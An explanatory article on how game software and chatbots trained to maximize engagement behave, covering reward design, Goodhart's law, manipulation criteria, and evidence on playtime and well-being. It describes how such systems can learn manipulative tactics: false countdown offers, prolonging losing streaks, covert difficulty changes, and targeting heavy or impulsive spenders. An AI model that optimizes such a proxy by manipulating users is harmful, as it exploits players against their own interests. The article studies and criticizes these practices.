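# What AI Systems Learn to Do When They Are Trained to Maximize Player Engagement

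## What it means to train a system on engagement

Player engagement is the part of people's activity in a game that a company can measure: sessions, minutes, rounds, messages, and return visits. Many game companies run software that changes a game while people play it, and they tune or train that software to raise those numbers. Some developers now train AI characters and chatbots on similar scores. Engagement and enjoyment often rise together, but they are different, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from that difference.

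When a player has just lost three rounds in a row, the software has to choose what comes next, which might be an easier board, a weaker opponent, a consoling message or a discount on extra lives. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a popular player-versus-player game made by Electronic Arts, 5.1% of players who had lost three straight matches then stopped playing for at least seven days. The lowest rates, 2.6 to 2.7%, came after recent records such as two losses followed by a win.

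These figures do not establish that a win after three straight losses would keep a player in the game. People who lose three times running may be newer to the game or less attached to it, and some of them would have left even if they had won the fourth round. Players who won twice and then lost also had a 4.9% risk of leaving, so a losing streak is not the only warning sign. Designing software to act on such a table means assuming that the pattern is causal.

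### Why continued play is worth money

According to a Tampere University page on churn (players abandoning a game), a traditional game earns its developer the same amount whether or not the buyer finishes it. A free-to-play game costs nothing to download and earns money from optional purchases, so it brings in money only while people keep playing. Publishers of full-price games now depend on continued play too. Take-Two Interactive (2026), which publishes *Grand Theft Auto* and *NBA 2K*, reported net bookings of $6.72 billion for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. About 78% of that was "recurrent consumer spending", which the company describes as "generated from ongoing consumer engagement". This category covers virtual currency, add-on content, in-game purchases and in-game advertising.

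The pressure is likely to grow. The market-research firm Newzoo forecasts a games market of $213.9 billion in 2026 and expects growth to come more from keeping and monetizing existing players than from new ones, according to Parlons Jeux's *Le marché du jeu vidéo devrait atteindre 213,9 milliards de dollars* (2026). This is why companies make live games, which they keep running as a service after release, with events, rewards, messages and offers that they can change on any day.

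### The learning loop

The operator of a live game can repeatedly observe a player, act, measure what the player does next, and update the system. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the following notation for such a loop. At each decision time *t*, the system observes a state *S*ₜ, takes an action *A*ₜ and receives a reward *R*ₜ, a number coded so that higher is better. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. For the player with three losses, the state might include the recent results, the hour and the days since installation, and the action is offering the easier board. The reward might be 1 if the player starts another round within ten minutes and 0 otherwise.

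An algorithm can make the update while the system runs, or staff can study the logs and release a new version. Gazi and colleagues describe real-world practice as repeated cycles of both. A studio that tries several rules and keeps whichever one raised return visits is also optimizing, only more slowly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that even when each model in a recommender system pursues a short-term metric, repeated retraining and tuning may push the system towards long-term strategies that raise profit.

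Logs record only what followed the action the software took. If every player with three losses got the easier board, the data can't show how those players would have responded to a harder one. Operators get round this by making some choices at random. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live system that chose among five push messages and picked one at random 10% of the time. But a bad choice can annoy players or drive them away for good. The data also shift along with the system, because personalized content shapes the behaviour the system observes next (Luo, Li and colleagues, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

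### Four ways to choose the next action

The simplest system is a hand-written rule, such as lowering the difficulty by one step after three losses. A designer sets the condition and the response, and the rule changes only when the designer edits it.

Some systems divide the work between a predictive model and an optimizer. One example is EOMM, a matchmaking system designed by Chen and colleagues. For every possible pair of waiting players, it uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each result is, and past data to estimate how likely each player is to leave after that result. It then adds the two players' risks of leaving. A separate algorithm pairs everyone so that the total risk is as small as possible. Chen and colleagues note that the objective could equally be time in the game "or even spending"; the search for the best pairing would not change.

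A contextual bandit learns by trial and error which action yields the most reward in a given situation. (The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the actions "arms".) It estimates Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*], the average reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It ignores how an action affects later situations and rewards.

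In full reinforcement learning, a system learns sequences of actions, and each action can change the next state. The system maximizes the expected value of a sum of rewards over time, *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. Gazi and colleagues give the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 decisions when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

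How far ahead a system counts engagement can change what it chooses. Suppose an easy board leads to 1 more round today and 2 tomorrow, while a hard but fair board leads to 0.6 today and 3 tomorrow, because the player has learned something. A bandit rewarded only for today's rounds chooses the easy board. A reinforcement learner that makes one decision a day and weights tomorrow's rounds by γ values the easy board at 1 + 2γ and the hard one at 0.6 + 3γ, so it chooses the hard board when γ is above 0.4. The longer view serves the player in this example, but it may not in others, because a system that counts the distant future can also gain by changing what the player will want later.

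### What the designer wants, what the reward counts, what the policy does

A designer may want people to have a good evening and come back next week, but reward the system for the number of rounds started within ten minutes. The system may then learn to reliably match anyone who has lost three times with a weak opponent, which increases the number of rounds but spoils the evening for players who notice. People who argue about engagement systems often confuse the designer's goal, the reward, and the learned policy, defending a policy by the designer's intentions or condemning it by the wording of the reward.

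*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) gives a rare description of a commercial reward. Dream11, a fantasy-sports platform, used a bandit to choose which contests to show each user, and first tested it on 6 million people in February and March 2025. The reward gave revenue a weight of 1.0, short-term engagement 0.5 and long-term retention 0.5. Retention is the share of players who come back within some period, so it depends heavily on the period chosen. None of the three terms measures whether people enjoyed the contests or regretted the money they spent. The designers may have cared about both, but the bandit could optimize only what its reward included. Improving those quantities does not necessarily improve the ones left out. Luo and colleagues treat engagement, challenge and perceived fairness as distinct targets in difficulty adjustment, where a gain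 in one does not guarantee a gain in the others.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* applies it to recommender systems. Minutes played may track enjoyment while nobody is trying to raise them. Once a system searches for ways to raise them, it will also find some that don't add enjoyment, such as a daily streak that people are afraid to break.

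Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises and then lowers the "true" reward in small artificial worlds (grids, trees and random networks of states). They drew a true reward at random, built a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, and optimized each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Myopic agents, which give little weight to later rewards, were less affected.

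The explanation is geometric: if every policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the policies fill a many-sided solid. Each reward corresponds to a direction in that solid, and training pushes the policy towards the corner farthest in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction, they share that corner. Past a critical angle they do not, and the last stretch of training moves the policy to a corner that scores worse on the true reward than earlier policies did. The 19.3% figure comes from randomly drawn rewards, so it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial games. It does show that the reversal is common but not inevitable, and that a proxy that worked in a cautious trial may fail when the same company optimizes it harder.

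The severity of the failure depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that problems start when this gap is more likely than the goal to take extreme values. Under strong optimization, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero in the weak case, so further effort is wasted, and turns negative in the strong case, so further effort does harm. For minutes played, the gap consists of everything other than enjoyment that keeps a person playing. If compulsion can produce a fourteen-hour session and enjoyment rarely does, the longest sessions are poor evidence of enjoyment.

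None of this requires the software to want anything. After each trial, the update raises the estimated value of actions that were followed by a high reward, and the policy takes those actions more often. After millions of rounds, the system's behaviour looks purposeful. We can then describe its learned objective, meaning the aim that best predicts what it does, and ask whether that aim matches the designer's. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test the matchmaker this way, researchers could retrain it on simulated players who leave when they get easy wins. If it stops giving easy wins, then the earlier ones were serving retention, but if it continues, its behaviour needs another explanation.

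### Manipulation, persuasion and good design

All game design influences people. The concern is manipulation, which is influence that works by evading or exploiting a person's judgement, often covertly and against their interests. Philosophers still dispute its exact boundary, and Carroll and colleagues list four features to look for instead of giving a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that they are making no claim about minds and that designers remain responsible. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. For *harm*, the researchers cite a comparison of whether the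 person would have been better off, on balance, without the action.

Suppose the player sees an offer of extra lives with a two-minute countdown that restarts whenever it runs out. Purchases raise the reward, so the system has an incentive to show the countdown. If the system shows it mainly to people who respond to it, and would drop it if the countdown stopped working, there is also intent. The player does not know that the deadline is false and buys something they would have rejected after thinking calmly. This is a dark pattern, a design that leads people to act against their own interests or without real consent. Designers have generally made dark patterns by hand, but a trained system could arrive at one that nobody designed.

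Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are each hard to apply as criteria in practice. A system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Covertness is hard to pin down because most people are unaware of something about nearly every system they use, and asking them whether software influenced them nudges them to answer yes. Measuring harm requires a baseline, such as the same player without the system or with a different one, and choosing that baseline is a value judgement.

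The boundary between manipulation and persuasion is clearer. Carroll and colleagues consider people persuaded if they know that something is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it, and coerced if they know but do not agree. Ordinary good design often has the same incentive as manipulation. Their example is a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning, which can only work by changing what students believe. The same is true of a game that teaches its rules clearly or openly offers an easier board.

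Silent easing is harder to classify. Many players might be glad of an easier board after three losses, and might enjoy it less if a label announced it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, silent easing to retain players may well be manipulation, even if they enjoy it. A definition that also requires harm would exclude most silent easing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases, and this looks like one of them. Secrecy is a reason to examine a practice more closely, but a better test is whether players would object if they learned what the software did and why. There is little doubt that they would object to the false countdown.

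### Ranking the evidence

Claims about engagement-trained systems rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. The list below ranks the evidence on what such a system learns to do, from weakest to strongest.

1. **A mathematical optimum** identifies the policy that would score highest if certain assumptions held. It reveals an incentive. A real system may never find that policy, or the assumptions may be wrong.

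2. **A simulation** runs the optimizer against modelled players. The engagement gains that Chen and colleagues report for EOMM are of this kind, from a simulation built on real game data. A simulation shows that an algorithm can find the behaviour, but Luo and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a model of players' emotions can exploit the errors in that model.

3. **A field experiment** assigns real players at random to different systems. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), on the layout of shopping pages, insists on live tests because logs cannot show what untried actions would have earned. For effects on people, nothing else ranks as high. It can still say little about what the system learned. *FAST-Q* (2025) reports a live test of a reinforcement learner on the card-game platform RummyCircle, with 20% of users on each of five policies, and a gain over rival methods of at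 least 0.2% in engagement and return times. That figure leaves open which offers the system learned to make, to whom, and whether the players were glad of them.

4. **A trained model's observed behaviour** is the direct evidence: what the system does, in which situations, and whether it goes on doing so when conditions change. Observations from a laboratory need not carry over to a commercial product, and for live products they are scarce. Carroll and colleagues explain why in the case of recommender systems: outsiders need the owner's permission to study a deployed system, and owners seldom grant it when the findings might embarrass them.

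## Choosing what to measure

Someone has to choose which measure the system is trained to raise. Most candidates come from a game's logs, but the studio has to ask players for ratings. The table below lists what each measure misses and what a system would have an incentive to do if that measure were its whole reward. The right-hand column lists only incentives, not observed behavior.

| Reward | What it leaves out | Behaviour it would favour |
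|---|---|---|
| Session length | Whether the minutes were any good; whether the player comes back | Slow progress, long matches, few natural places to stop |
| Rounds started | How satisfying each round was | Short rounds, instant restarts, near misses that invite another try |
| Next-day retention | Everything after tomorrow; why the player returned | Gifts that players can collect only tomorrow, daily streaks |
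| 30-day retention | How people felt about the month | Long-term goals and friendships, but also fear of losing accumulated progress |
| Spending | Players who never pay; regret | Offers timed to moments of frustration, attention to a few heavy spenders |
| Lifetime value (all the revenue a company expects from one player) | The same as spending, plus errors in the forecast | Keeping likely spenders and neglecting everyone else |
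| Players' ratings | People who have left or who ignore the question | Easy, pleasant rounds, and asking just after a win |

Several of these rewards conflict. A system rewarded for minutes played gains from one 40-minute match, while a system rewarded for rounds played gains from ten 4-minute ones. A reward for spending can conflict with both. The puzzle game *Royal Match* earns all its revenue from coins, which players use to buy things such as extra moves, according to Naavik's *Royal Match finding success through iteration*. A player who clears a level with moves to spare has no reason to buy more, so a system rewarded only for coins spent would gain from levels where players run out of moves just before finishing. This doesn't show whether the game's developer tunes levels that way.

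Companies also use one metric to stand in for another. *Rapid Prediction of Player Retention in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2016) had no spending data, so it treated players who started a round between 60 and 67 days after installation as potentially valuable. They made up 15.2% of the sample. Among players who counted as retained in the short term, only 30.9% met the 60-day standard. A system rewarded for short-term retention would also have counted the other 69.1% as successes.

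### How far ahead to look

In an invented example, a studio shows each of two designs to 100,000 new players. With design A, 34% return for another session on the same day and 11% are still playing at day 30. With design B, the figures are 30% and 13%. The margins of error for these differences are about 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points, so chance does not explain either one. The studio would choose A if it measured only same-day returns, but B if it measured how many players remained at day 30.

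A studio that combines the two measures must still choose how much weight to give each. A leads by 4,000 people who return the same day, and B leads by 2,000 who are still active on day 30, so A wins if a same-day return counts for more than half as much as a player active on day 30. A studio that weighted them equally, as Dream11 did with short-term engagement and long-term retention, would ship A. But suppose each same-day return earns 10 cents from advertising and each player active on day 30 goes on to spend $3. A's lead is then worth $400 and B's is worth $6,000, so a reward based on lifetime value favors B. The studio still can't tell from these calculations whether B is the better game or merely has the more effective daily streak.

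Studios can track players over several time windows at once. A public dataset from the mobile game *Cookie Cats*, which CoCalc hosts, covers 90,189 players in a test that moved a gate from level 30 to level 40. It lists each player's rounds over 14 days and whether they came back after one day and after seven. A 30-day window ties up players and staff for a month in each experiment, and makes it hard to determine which of a learning system's many actions earned the reward. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that companies often base decisions on short-term results even though they intend the change to last.

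A common compromise is a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measures and facts about the users. The best evidence that this can work comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reviewed 200 past experiments on the company's personalization algorithms. In about 95% of cases, predictions from two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data.

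The method assumes that the short-run measures capture every way a change affects the long run. That may be true for most changes a product team thinks of, but it is a less safe assumption once a system optimizes the two-week number, which is Goodhart's problem again. For example, a game might keep people playing by making them angry. The extra rounds would appear in the data immediately, but the resentful players would quit later.

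### When losing brings players back

In *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems*, Linxia Gong (2025) describes running into this problem during matchmaking research from 2017 to 2021. Gong's team observed that certain patterns of wins and losses could raise same-day retention. Later research found that a sudden win after a losing streak often reduced retention. Gong writes that anyone who followed the data alone might have designed a system that keeps losing players losing. Developers could see that this was wrong, and Gong's reason is that "rage retention inevitably leads to rage quit".

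This looks like the opposite of the pattern in Electronic Arts' data, where players who won after two losses had a low risk of leaving. Both findings could be true, because a player who finally wins may happily stop for the night and return another day, which a same-day metric counts as a failure. The games were also different. Gong's post contains no figures, so "inevitably" is a practitioner's judgement. It is still useful testimony, because Gong built such systems and describes the metric failing.

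Gong proposes three remedies. The first is a metric that better captures eventual churn, so that the team can prove the harm. Gong says that choosing the metric's time window depends heavily on experience. The new metric would correct the error about rage, but the system would still maximize retention and would keep any behavior that holds people for longer than the new window.

The second remedy is a rule that designers add by hand. Matchmakers commonly find opponents of similar skill using an Elo rating, a number that rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. Gong suggests keeping both a long-term and a short-term rating, because people have good and bad days. If a player with a long-term rating of 1500 has just lost four times in a row, the system cuts the short-term rating sharply, say to 1350, and looks for opponents near that level until the player wins. It then raises the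 rating gradually. If the losses continue past a set threshold, it cuts the rating further. The rule applies regardless of the retention data, so the optimizer cannot learn to prolong the losing streak. However, the rule makes the game easier without telling the player, which brings the problems of secrecy.

Gong advises developers to trust their intuition when it conflicts with retention data, since "fun is something you can feel, not just measure". Intuition did catch the error in this case, but outsiders can't check a developer's intuition, and developers whose income depends on the metric may not always feel the conflict. Gong also notes that early systems often used balance as a proxy for match quality, even though an evenly scored match can drag on too long or frustrate players.

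### Long sessions and return visits

Evidence from a chatbot suggests that longer sessions do not always lead to more return visits, so the choice between those two metrics matters. Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot with the personality of a 21-year-old woman, on several messaging platforms from 2016 to 2019, before large language models became dominant in the field. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, analysed the complete logs of 2,000 users, 500 from each of four platforms. They counted one user message and Zo's reply as an exchange, and ended a session when the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes.

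Brinkman and Grudin found that the tenth of users with the longest average sessions tended to have fewer sessions than others, while the tenth with the most sessions tended to have shorter ones. They ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if people then stop coming back, which matters to anyone considering conversation length as a reward. They say their correlational data cannot settle the question.

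This pattern could arise even if long conversations drove no one away. A curious person might test Zo for two hours and then leave satisfied. Zo also kept almost no memory between sessions, so people who had confided in it found the next day that it had forgotten everything. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. An average over one or two sessions varies more than an average over thirty, so people with few sessions will be overrepresented at both extremes of any ranking by average length.

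Differences between users further complicate the choice of what to measure. Analysts sorted the sample by apparent motive. Users who treated Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, while those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges. People who mainly used Zo's games and other set skills averaged only 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges, although the team had expected games to bring people back. Another group did little but curse at Zo, often continuing after it had stopped replying. Their engagement was also above average, so message counts are a poor measure of users' experience.

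On a content platform, the relationship was reversed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared sessions above and below nine thresholds between 2 and 38 minutes, and at every threshold users returned sooner after the longer sessions. At 20 minutes, the median difference was about 2.7 hours. This evidence is also observational, and keen users probably have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. A company would have to lengthen some sessions at random to find out whether longer sessions cause people to return. The paper also found that heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of retention, and that saving items and exploring a subject in depth were more reliable signs.

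### Whether playtime tracks welfare

There is a reasonable case for treating playtime as a sign of enjoyment. Most adults play voluntarily, can stop when they like and have other things to do, so the time they spend on a game is evidence that they value it. Bored players usually leave. Playtime is also harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, and it covers everyone who plays.

For years researchers could test whether playtime was related to well-being only by asking people how much they played, which people remember badly. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) instead matched surveys to play logs from Electronic Arts and Nintendo. Its main analysis covered 468 players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and 2,537 players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. Ten more hours of play over two weeks was associated with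 well-being 0.10 standard deviations higher in the first game and 0.06 higher in the second. These differences are small, and playtime accounted for about 1% of the variation in well-being between players. Because players were surveyed only once, during the pandemic, the study cannot show whether playing improved well-being or happier people played more.

Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed a larger group of players over time in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*. They combined six weeks of logs from seven publishers with three rounds of surveys, for 38,935 players. Their model compared each person with their own usual level, which removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as income or temperament. An extra hour of play a day changed later mood by 0.03 points on a 13-point scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and life satisfaction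 by −0.04 points on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). They estimated that an average player would need to play ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

The study's weakest point is its sample. For most of the publishers, only 0.1% to 3.0% of invited players responded, and those who later dropped out had reported lower life satisfaction and a stronger sense of playing under pressure than those who stayed. The estimated effect of play changed sign when Vuorre and colleagues assumed different levels of well-being among the dropouts.

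Later studies have mostly found that playtime predicts little about well-being. *Registered Report Evidence Suggests No Relationship Between Objectively Tracked Video Game Playtime* (Ballou, Sewall and colleagues) found no meaningful link over three months. Ballou told PsyPost that the average participant played for over two hours a day and that even the heaviest players showed no sign of impaired well-being. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) examined 703 American adults who played on the Nintendo Switch, measuring their playtime over windows from one hour to one year. It found no reliable association in any window, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out, partly because over half the sample had logged no play in the previous two weeks.

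These results count against the claim that playing more is generally bad for adults. But they give little support to optimizing for engagement, because none of the studies assigned people to play more or less. They tracked how long people chose to play, in games as the publishers ran them. If a system gains an extra hour by withholding a win, that hour may benefit the player less than the hours these studies tracked. And if natural changes in playtime barely affect well-being, a company cannot cite rising playtime as proof that its players are better off.

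Playtime is a weak guide to how good a session felt. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) followed 555 American players through 30 days of surveys and logs. On days when a game gave people more than their usual sense of choice, competence and connection, they were no more likely to play in the next 24 hours. The paper also analysed 101,602 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a cleaning game that prompted players to rate their experience roughly every ten minutes. Moving from the lowest to the highest score for choice and competence predicted a session only 5.9 minutes longer (the interval included zero) and a return 3.7 hours sooner. Everyone in these samples already liked games enough to play them, and a run of bad sessions might still drive people away over several months. But from one day to the next, habit and free time may matter more than how satisfying the last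 session was.

Averages can also hide players who gain and players who lose. In Vuorre and colleagues' data, people who played because they wanted to had slightly higher well-being afterwards, and people who felt pressured to play had slightly lower well-being, although the second estimate was uncertain. A reward measured in minutes counts both kinds of play equally. Because a minority of players account for so many of the hours, a system that maximizes total minutes can increase its reward most by influencing them, whether or not they are glad to be playing.

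The time of day matters too. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) linked logs and surveys for 1,578 British and American players. Each additional ten minutes of average daily play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of reporting poor sleep. Late-night play was not associated with measurably shorter sleep or lower general well-being. The study design cannot show that the games caused the poor sleep, but if they did, a reward that counts every minute equally would not reflect that harm.

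In the 2025 Nintendo study, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues asked people whether gaming had supported or interfered with their work, social life, thinking, emotions and daily routines. Each point closer to "supported" on the seven-point scale was associated with well-being about 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale, roughly ten times the size of any estimate for hours played. The questionnaire is new and unvalidated, and people who feel low may be quicker to blame their games. A studio could still put such questions to a random sample of players, including some who have left, and keep the answers out of the AI system's reward. If retention rose while the answers got worse, the studio would have a reason to stop the optimizer that it could not have found in its logs alone.

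## Modelling the player

An engagement system acts on one player at a time, so it needs a player model, which is a description or prediction of that person's tastes, skill, spending or risk of leaving. Designers built early models by watching and talking to players. Game companies now build them mostly from logs, which are better evidence of what players do than of why they do it.

### Types, motives and clusters

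The best-known set of player types comes from Richard Bartle, who ran a British MUD, a text-based virtual world that many people share. From November 1989 to May 1990, about 30 of its most experienced players debated what people want from such a game. In *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades*, Bartle (1996) drew four types from their several hundred posts. Achievers pursue points and levels, explorers try to discover how the world works, socialisers come for the company, and killers enjoy imposing themselves on others.

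Bartle used the types mainly to predict what happens to a population. For example, too many killers drive away the achievers they prey on, and then leave too because they have nobody worth attacking. The types are a weaker guide to individuals. Bartle wrote that most players lean a little towards all four and often drift between them, although he thought many had a primary style. He checked the scheme early on against his own observations, and reports in *Background to Players Who Suit MUDs Hat* that it seemed correct "at least for incarnations of MUD2", the game where the debate took place.

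In *Bartle's Types*, Nick Yee explains that he started from Bartle's types to list possible motives. He then tested the list on survey data. In *Motivations for Play in Online Games*, Yee (2006) used factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and identified ten motives in three groups: achievement, social and immersion. Each player gets a score on every motive, so someone can care a lot about both levels and friends. In *Online gaming motivations scale*, Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson (2012) developed a three-factor questionnaire with 2,072 American participants and 645 from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found that its scores predicted behaviour in the game.

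Motives also predict some differences in playing time. Hilgard and colleagues describe a survey in which people who played for arousal, diversion or social interaction spent more hours a week on games. The survey also measured challenge, competition and fantasy, which designers might expect to matter just as much, but Hilgard and colleagues do not list them among the motives linked to more play.

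Analysts can also use an algorithm to group players with similar logs, without asking them questions. These clusters describe how people played one game over one period. A player who hoards ammunition may be cautious by nature, or may just have reached a hard level. Luo and colleagues report that the groups change with the way analysts encode the data, the clustering method and the length of the observation. They also cite a study in which behaviour predicted how closely players matched a set of artificial personas, but not the style players attributed to themselves. Motive scores have better support than fixed types, and it is safest to treat a cluster as a summary of recent behaviour.

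### Predicting who will leave

Churn models predict a single event, the player quitting, without modelling personality. *A Difficulty-Aware Framework for Churn Prediction and Intervention in Games*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, illustrates the usual steps with a model built for a commercial tile-matching puzzle game.

The first step is to define a label. Li and colleagues followed 5,000 people who joined in early February 2020 and dropped those with fewer than three days of logins. They observed the remaining 4,089 for 30 days, then labelled as churned the 2,239 who did not play for the next seven days. A player who took an eight-day holiday at that point would count as churned. People who quit after one evening were not in the data.

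The team then turned each log into features, including sessions, playing time, highest level, purchases, and the number of in-game helps used. Li and colleagues also estimated how hard each player found the game. For each player they fitted a line, *expected retries = a × c + b*, where *c* is the average number of retries on a level across all players. Perceived difficulty is the player's actual retries minus the expected number. In the first ten days, players who found the game much harder than expected were the most likely to leave. After that, players who found it too easy were also at greater risk of leaving.

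In **training**, an algorithm learns how the features relate to the label, and the team then tests it on players who were not in the training data. The best of seven algorithms reached an AUC of 0.969 with basic features and 0.980 with the difficulty features added. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen churner above a randomly chosen stayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores probably overstate how well the model predicts churn, because some of the churners had left before day 10 of the 30-day window and their low login counts would have made them easy to identify. Identifying players who have already left is also less useful than predicting who is about to leave.

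**Calibration** is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates at which players actually leave. Of 100 players given a 30% risk of leaving, about 30 should leave. A model can rank players perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues report ranking and accuracy but not calibration. Even a calibrated model needs to be checked again after a major update or an advertising campaign that brings in different players.

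Finally, the company sets a **decision threshold**, the risk of leaving above which it gives a player a gift. Suppose a gift costs 20 cents, a player who stays is worth $4, and the gift persuades 10% of those who would otherwise leave to stay. The gift pays for itself when *risk* × 0.1 × $4 exceeds $0.20, so the threshold is 50%. If the model overstates risk by a factor of two, a player it rates at 60% has a true risk of 30%, and the company spends 20 cents to earn an average of 12 cents.

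### Lifetime value and high spenders

A lifetime-value model follows the same steps, but its label is an amount of money, such as a player's total spending in the first year. One common approach is to take each future month, multiply the chance that the player is still active by the amount a similar active player would spend, and add up the results. Many players in the data have not left yet, so analysts often use survival models, which can learn from a player who has stayed for 90 days so far even though their quitting date is unknown. To check calibration, analysts can sort players into ten groups by predicted value and compare each group's predicted revenue with its actual spending.

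Player spending is hard to model because a few people supply much of the money. In *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models*, Chen, Guitart and colleagues (2018) estimate that about 2% of players, whom the industry calls whales, supply up to half of a free-to-play game's revenue. If they supply half, the average whale spends 49 times as much as the average other player. The researchers compared neural networks with older statistical models of repeat purchases. Convolutional networks, which take the raw sequence of a player's actions as input, predicted individual spending best and were particularly good at identifying potential whales.

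Because high spenders are rare, even a good model will wrongly flag many players. If 200 of 10,000 players will become high spenders, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 160 future high spenders and 490 other players. When the flagged players receive special offers, about three-quarters of them are people who would not have become high spenders otherwise. Some may become high spenders because of the offers, and the next round of training will count them as correct predictions.

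The prediction also doesn't show why a person spends. A heavy spender may be a wealthy enthusiast or someone who is unable to stop, and a revenue label gives both the same high value. Among people who buy loot boxes (randomized paid rewards), those who spend more tend to have more gambling problems.

### Whom an action will change

Churn and lifetime-value models forecast what a player will do, but a company that wants to intervene needs to know how much its action would change that. Suppose a gift lowers player A's chance of leaving from 60% to 58%, and player B's from 30% to 15%. A risk model ranks A first because A is more likely to leave, while an effect model, which marketers call an uplift model, ranks B first because the gift lowers B's chance of leaving more. Giving the gift to 100 players like A would prevent about two departures, compared with about 15 for 100 players like B.

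With the 50% threshold in the earlier example, A would get the gift and B would not, which is the wrong decision in both cases. At $4 per retained player, giving the gift is worth 8 cents for A and 60 cents for B, and it costs 20 cents. The threshold was based on the assumption that the gift works equally well on everyone who is about to leave, but many people at high risk have already lost interest or have a new job. An action can even backfire, as when a "we miss you" message reminds someone to delete the game.

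To train an effect model, a company has to choose at random who gets the gift, and it needs far more data than for a risk model. With 1,000 players like A who get the gift and 1,000 who don't, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 2-point effect. Samples of the same size would easily be enough to detect B's 15-point effect.

Li and colleagues then tested an intervention in the live game. For each attempt at a level, their system made the player pass or fail, depending on which outcome its model associated with a lower risk of leaving. Over ten days, with about 14,600 players in each group, the share who played in the first week and then stopped fell by 19.7% relative to the control group, and total playing time rose by 11%. Because players were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the system as a whole kept people playing.

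The result is weaker evidence that the system had an accurate model of the players it was helping. The underlying model learned from logs which difficulty levels tended to precede the end of a session, and it treated those associations as causal. Li and colleagues report only averages, so the gain may have come from a minority of players who respond strongly to a timely win. They also give only relative changes, to protect the company's data, so a 19.7% fall could mean a drop from about 30% to 24% or from about 10% to 8%.

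Effect models make any goal easier to reach. They can identify the struggling beginners whom a tutorial would help learn the rules, or the players whose spending is easiest to change. The second group may include players with poor impulse control as well as players who would be delighted to hear of an offer.

### Features without names

In older models, analysts choose and name features such as "retries on the last level". Newer models build their own features from raw histories. One method, player2vec, treats a player's logged events like words in a text, hides some of them and trains a network to fill the gaps. The network turns each history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models can use. The player2vec paper evaluates the method mainly by how well it restores hidden events and by the groupings visible in the embeddings. A related system, Behavior Structformer, learned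 to predict session counts. Neither study independently checked whether its embeddings correspond to anything psychological.

Chess shows more clearly how much a player's history improves predictions. Maia4All, also described by Luo and colleagues, adapts a general model of human play to one person using about 20 of their games. It predicted that person's moves correctly 53.2% of the time, against 51.4% for an earlier model that used only the player's skill level. The gain is small, and predicting a player's moves is still some way from predicting what they enjoy.

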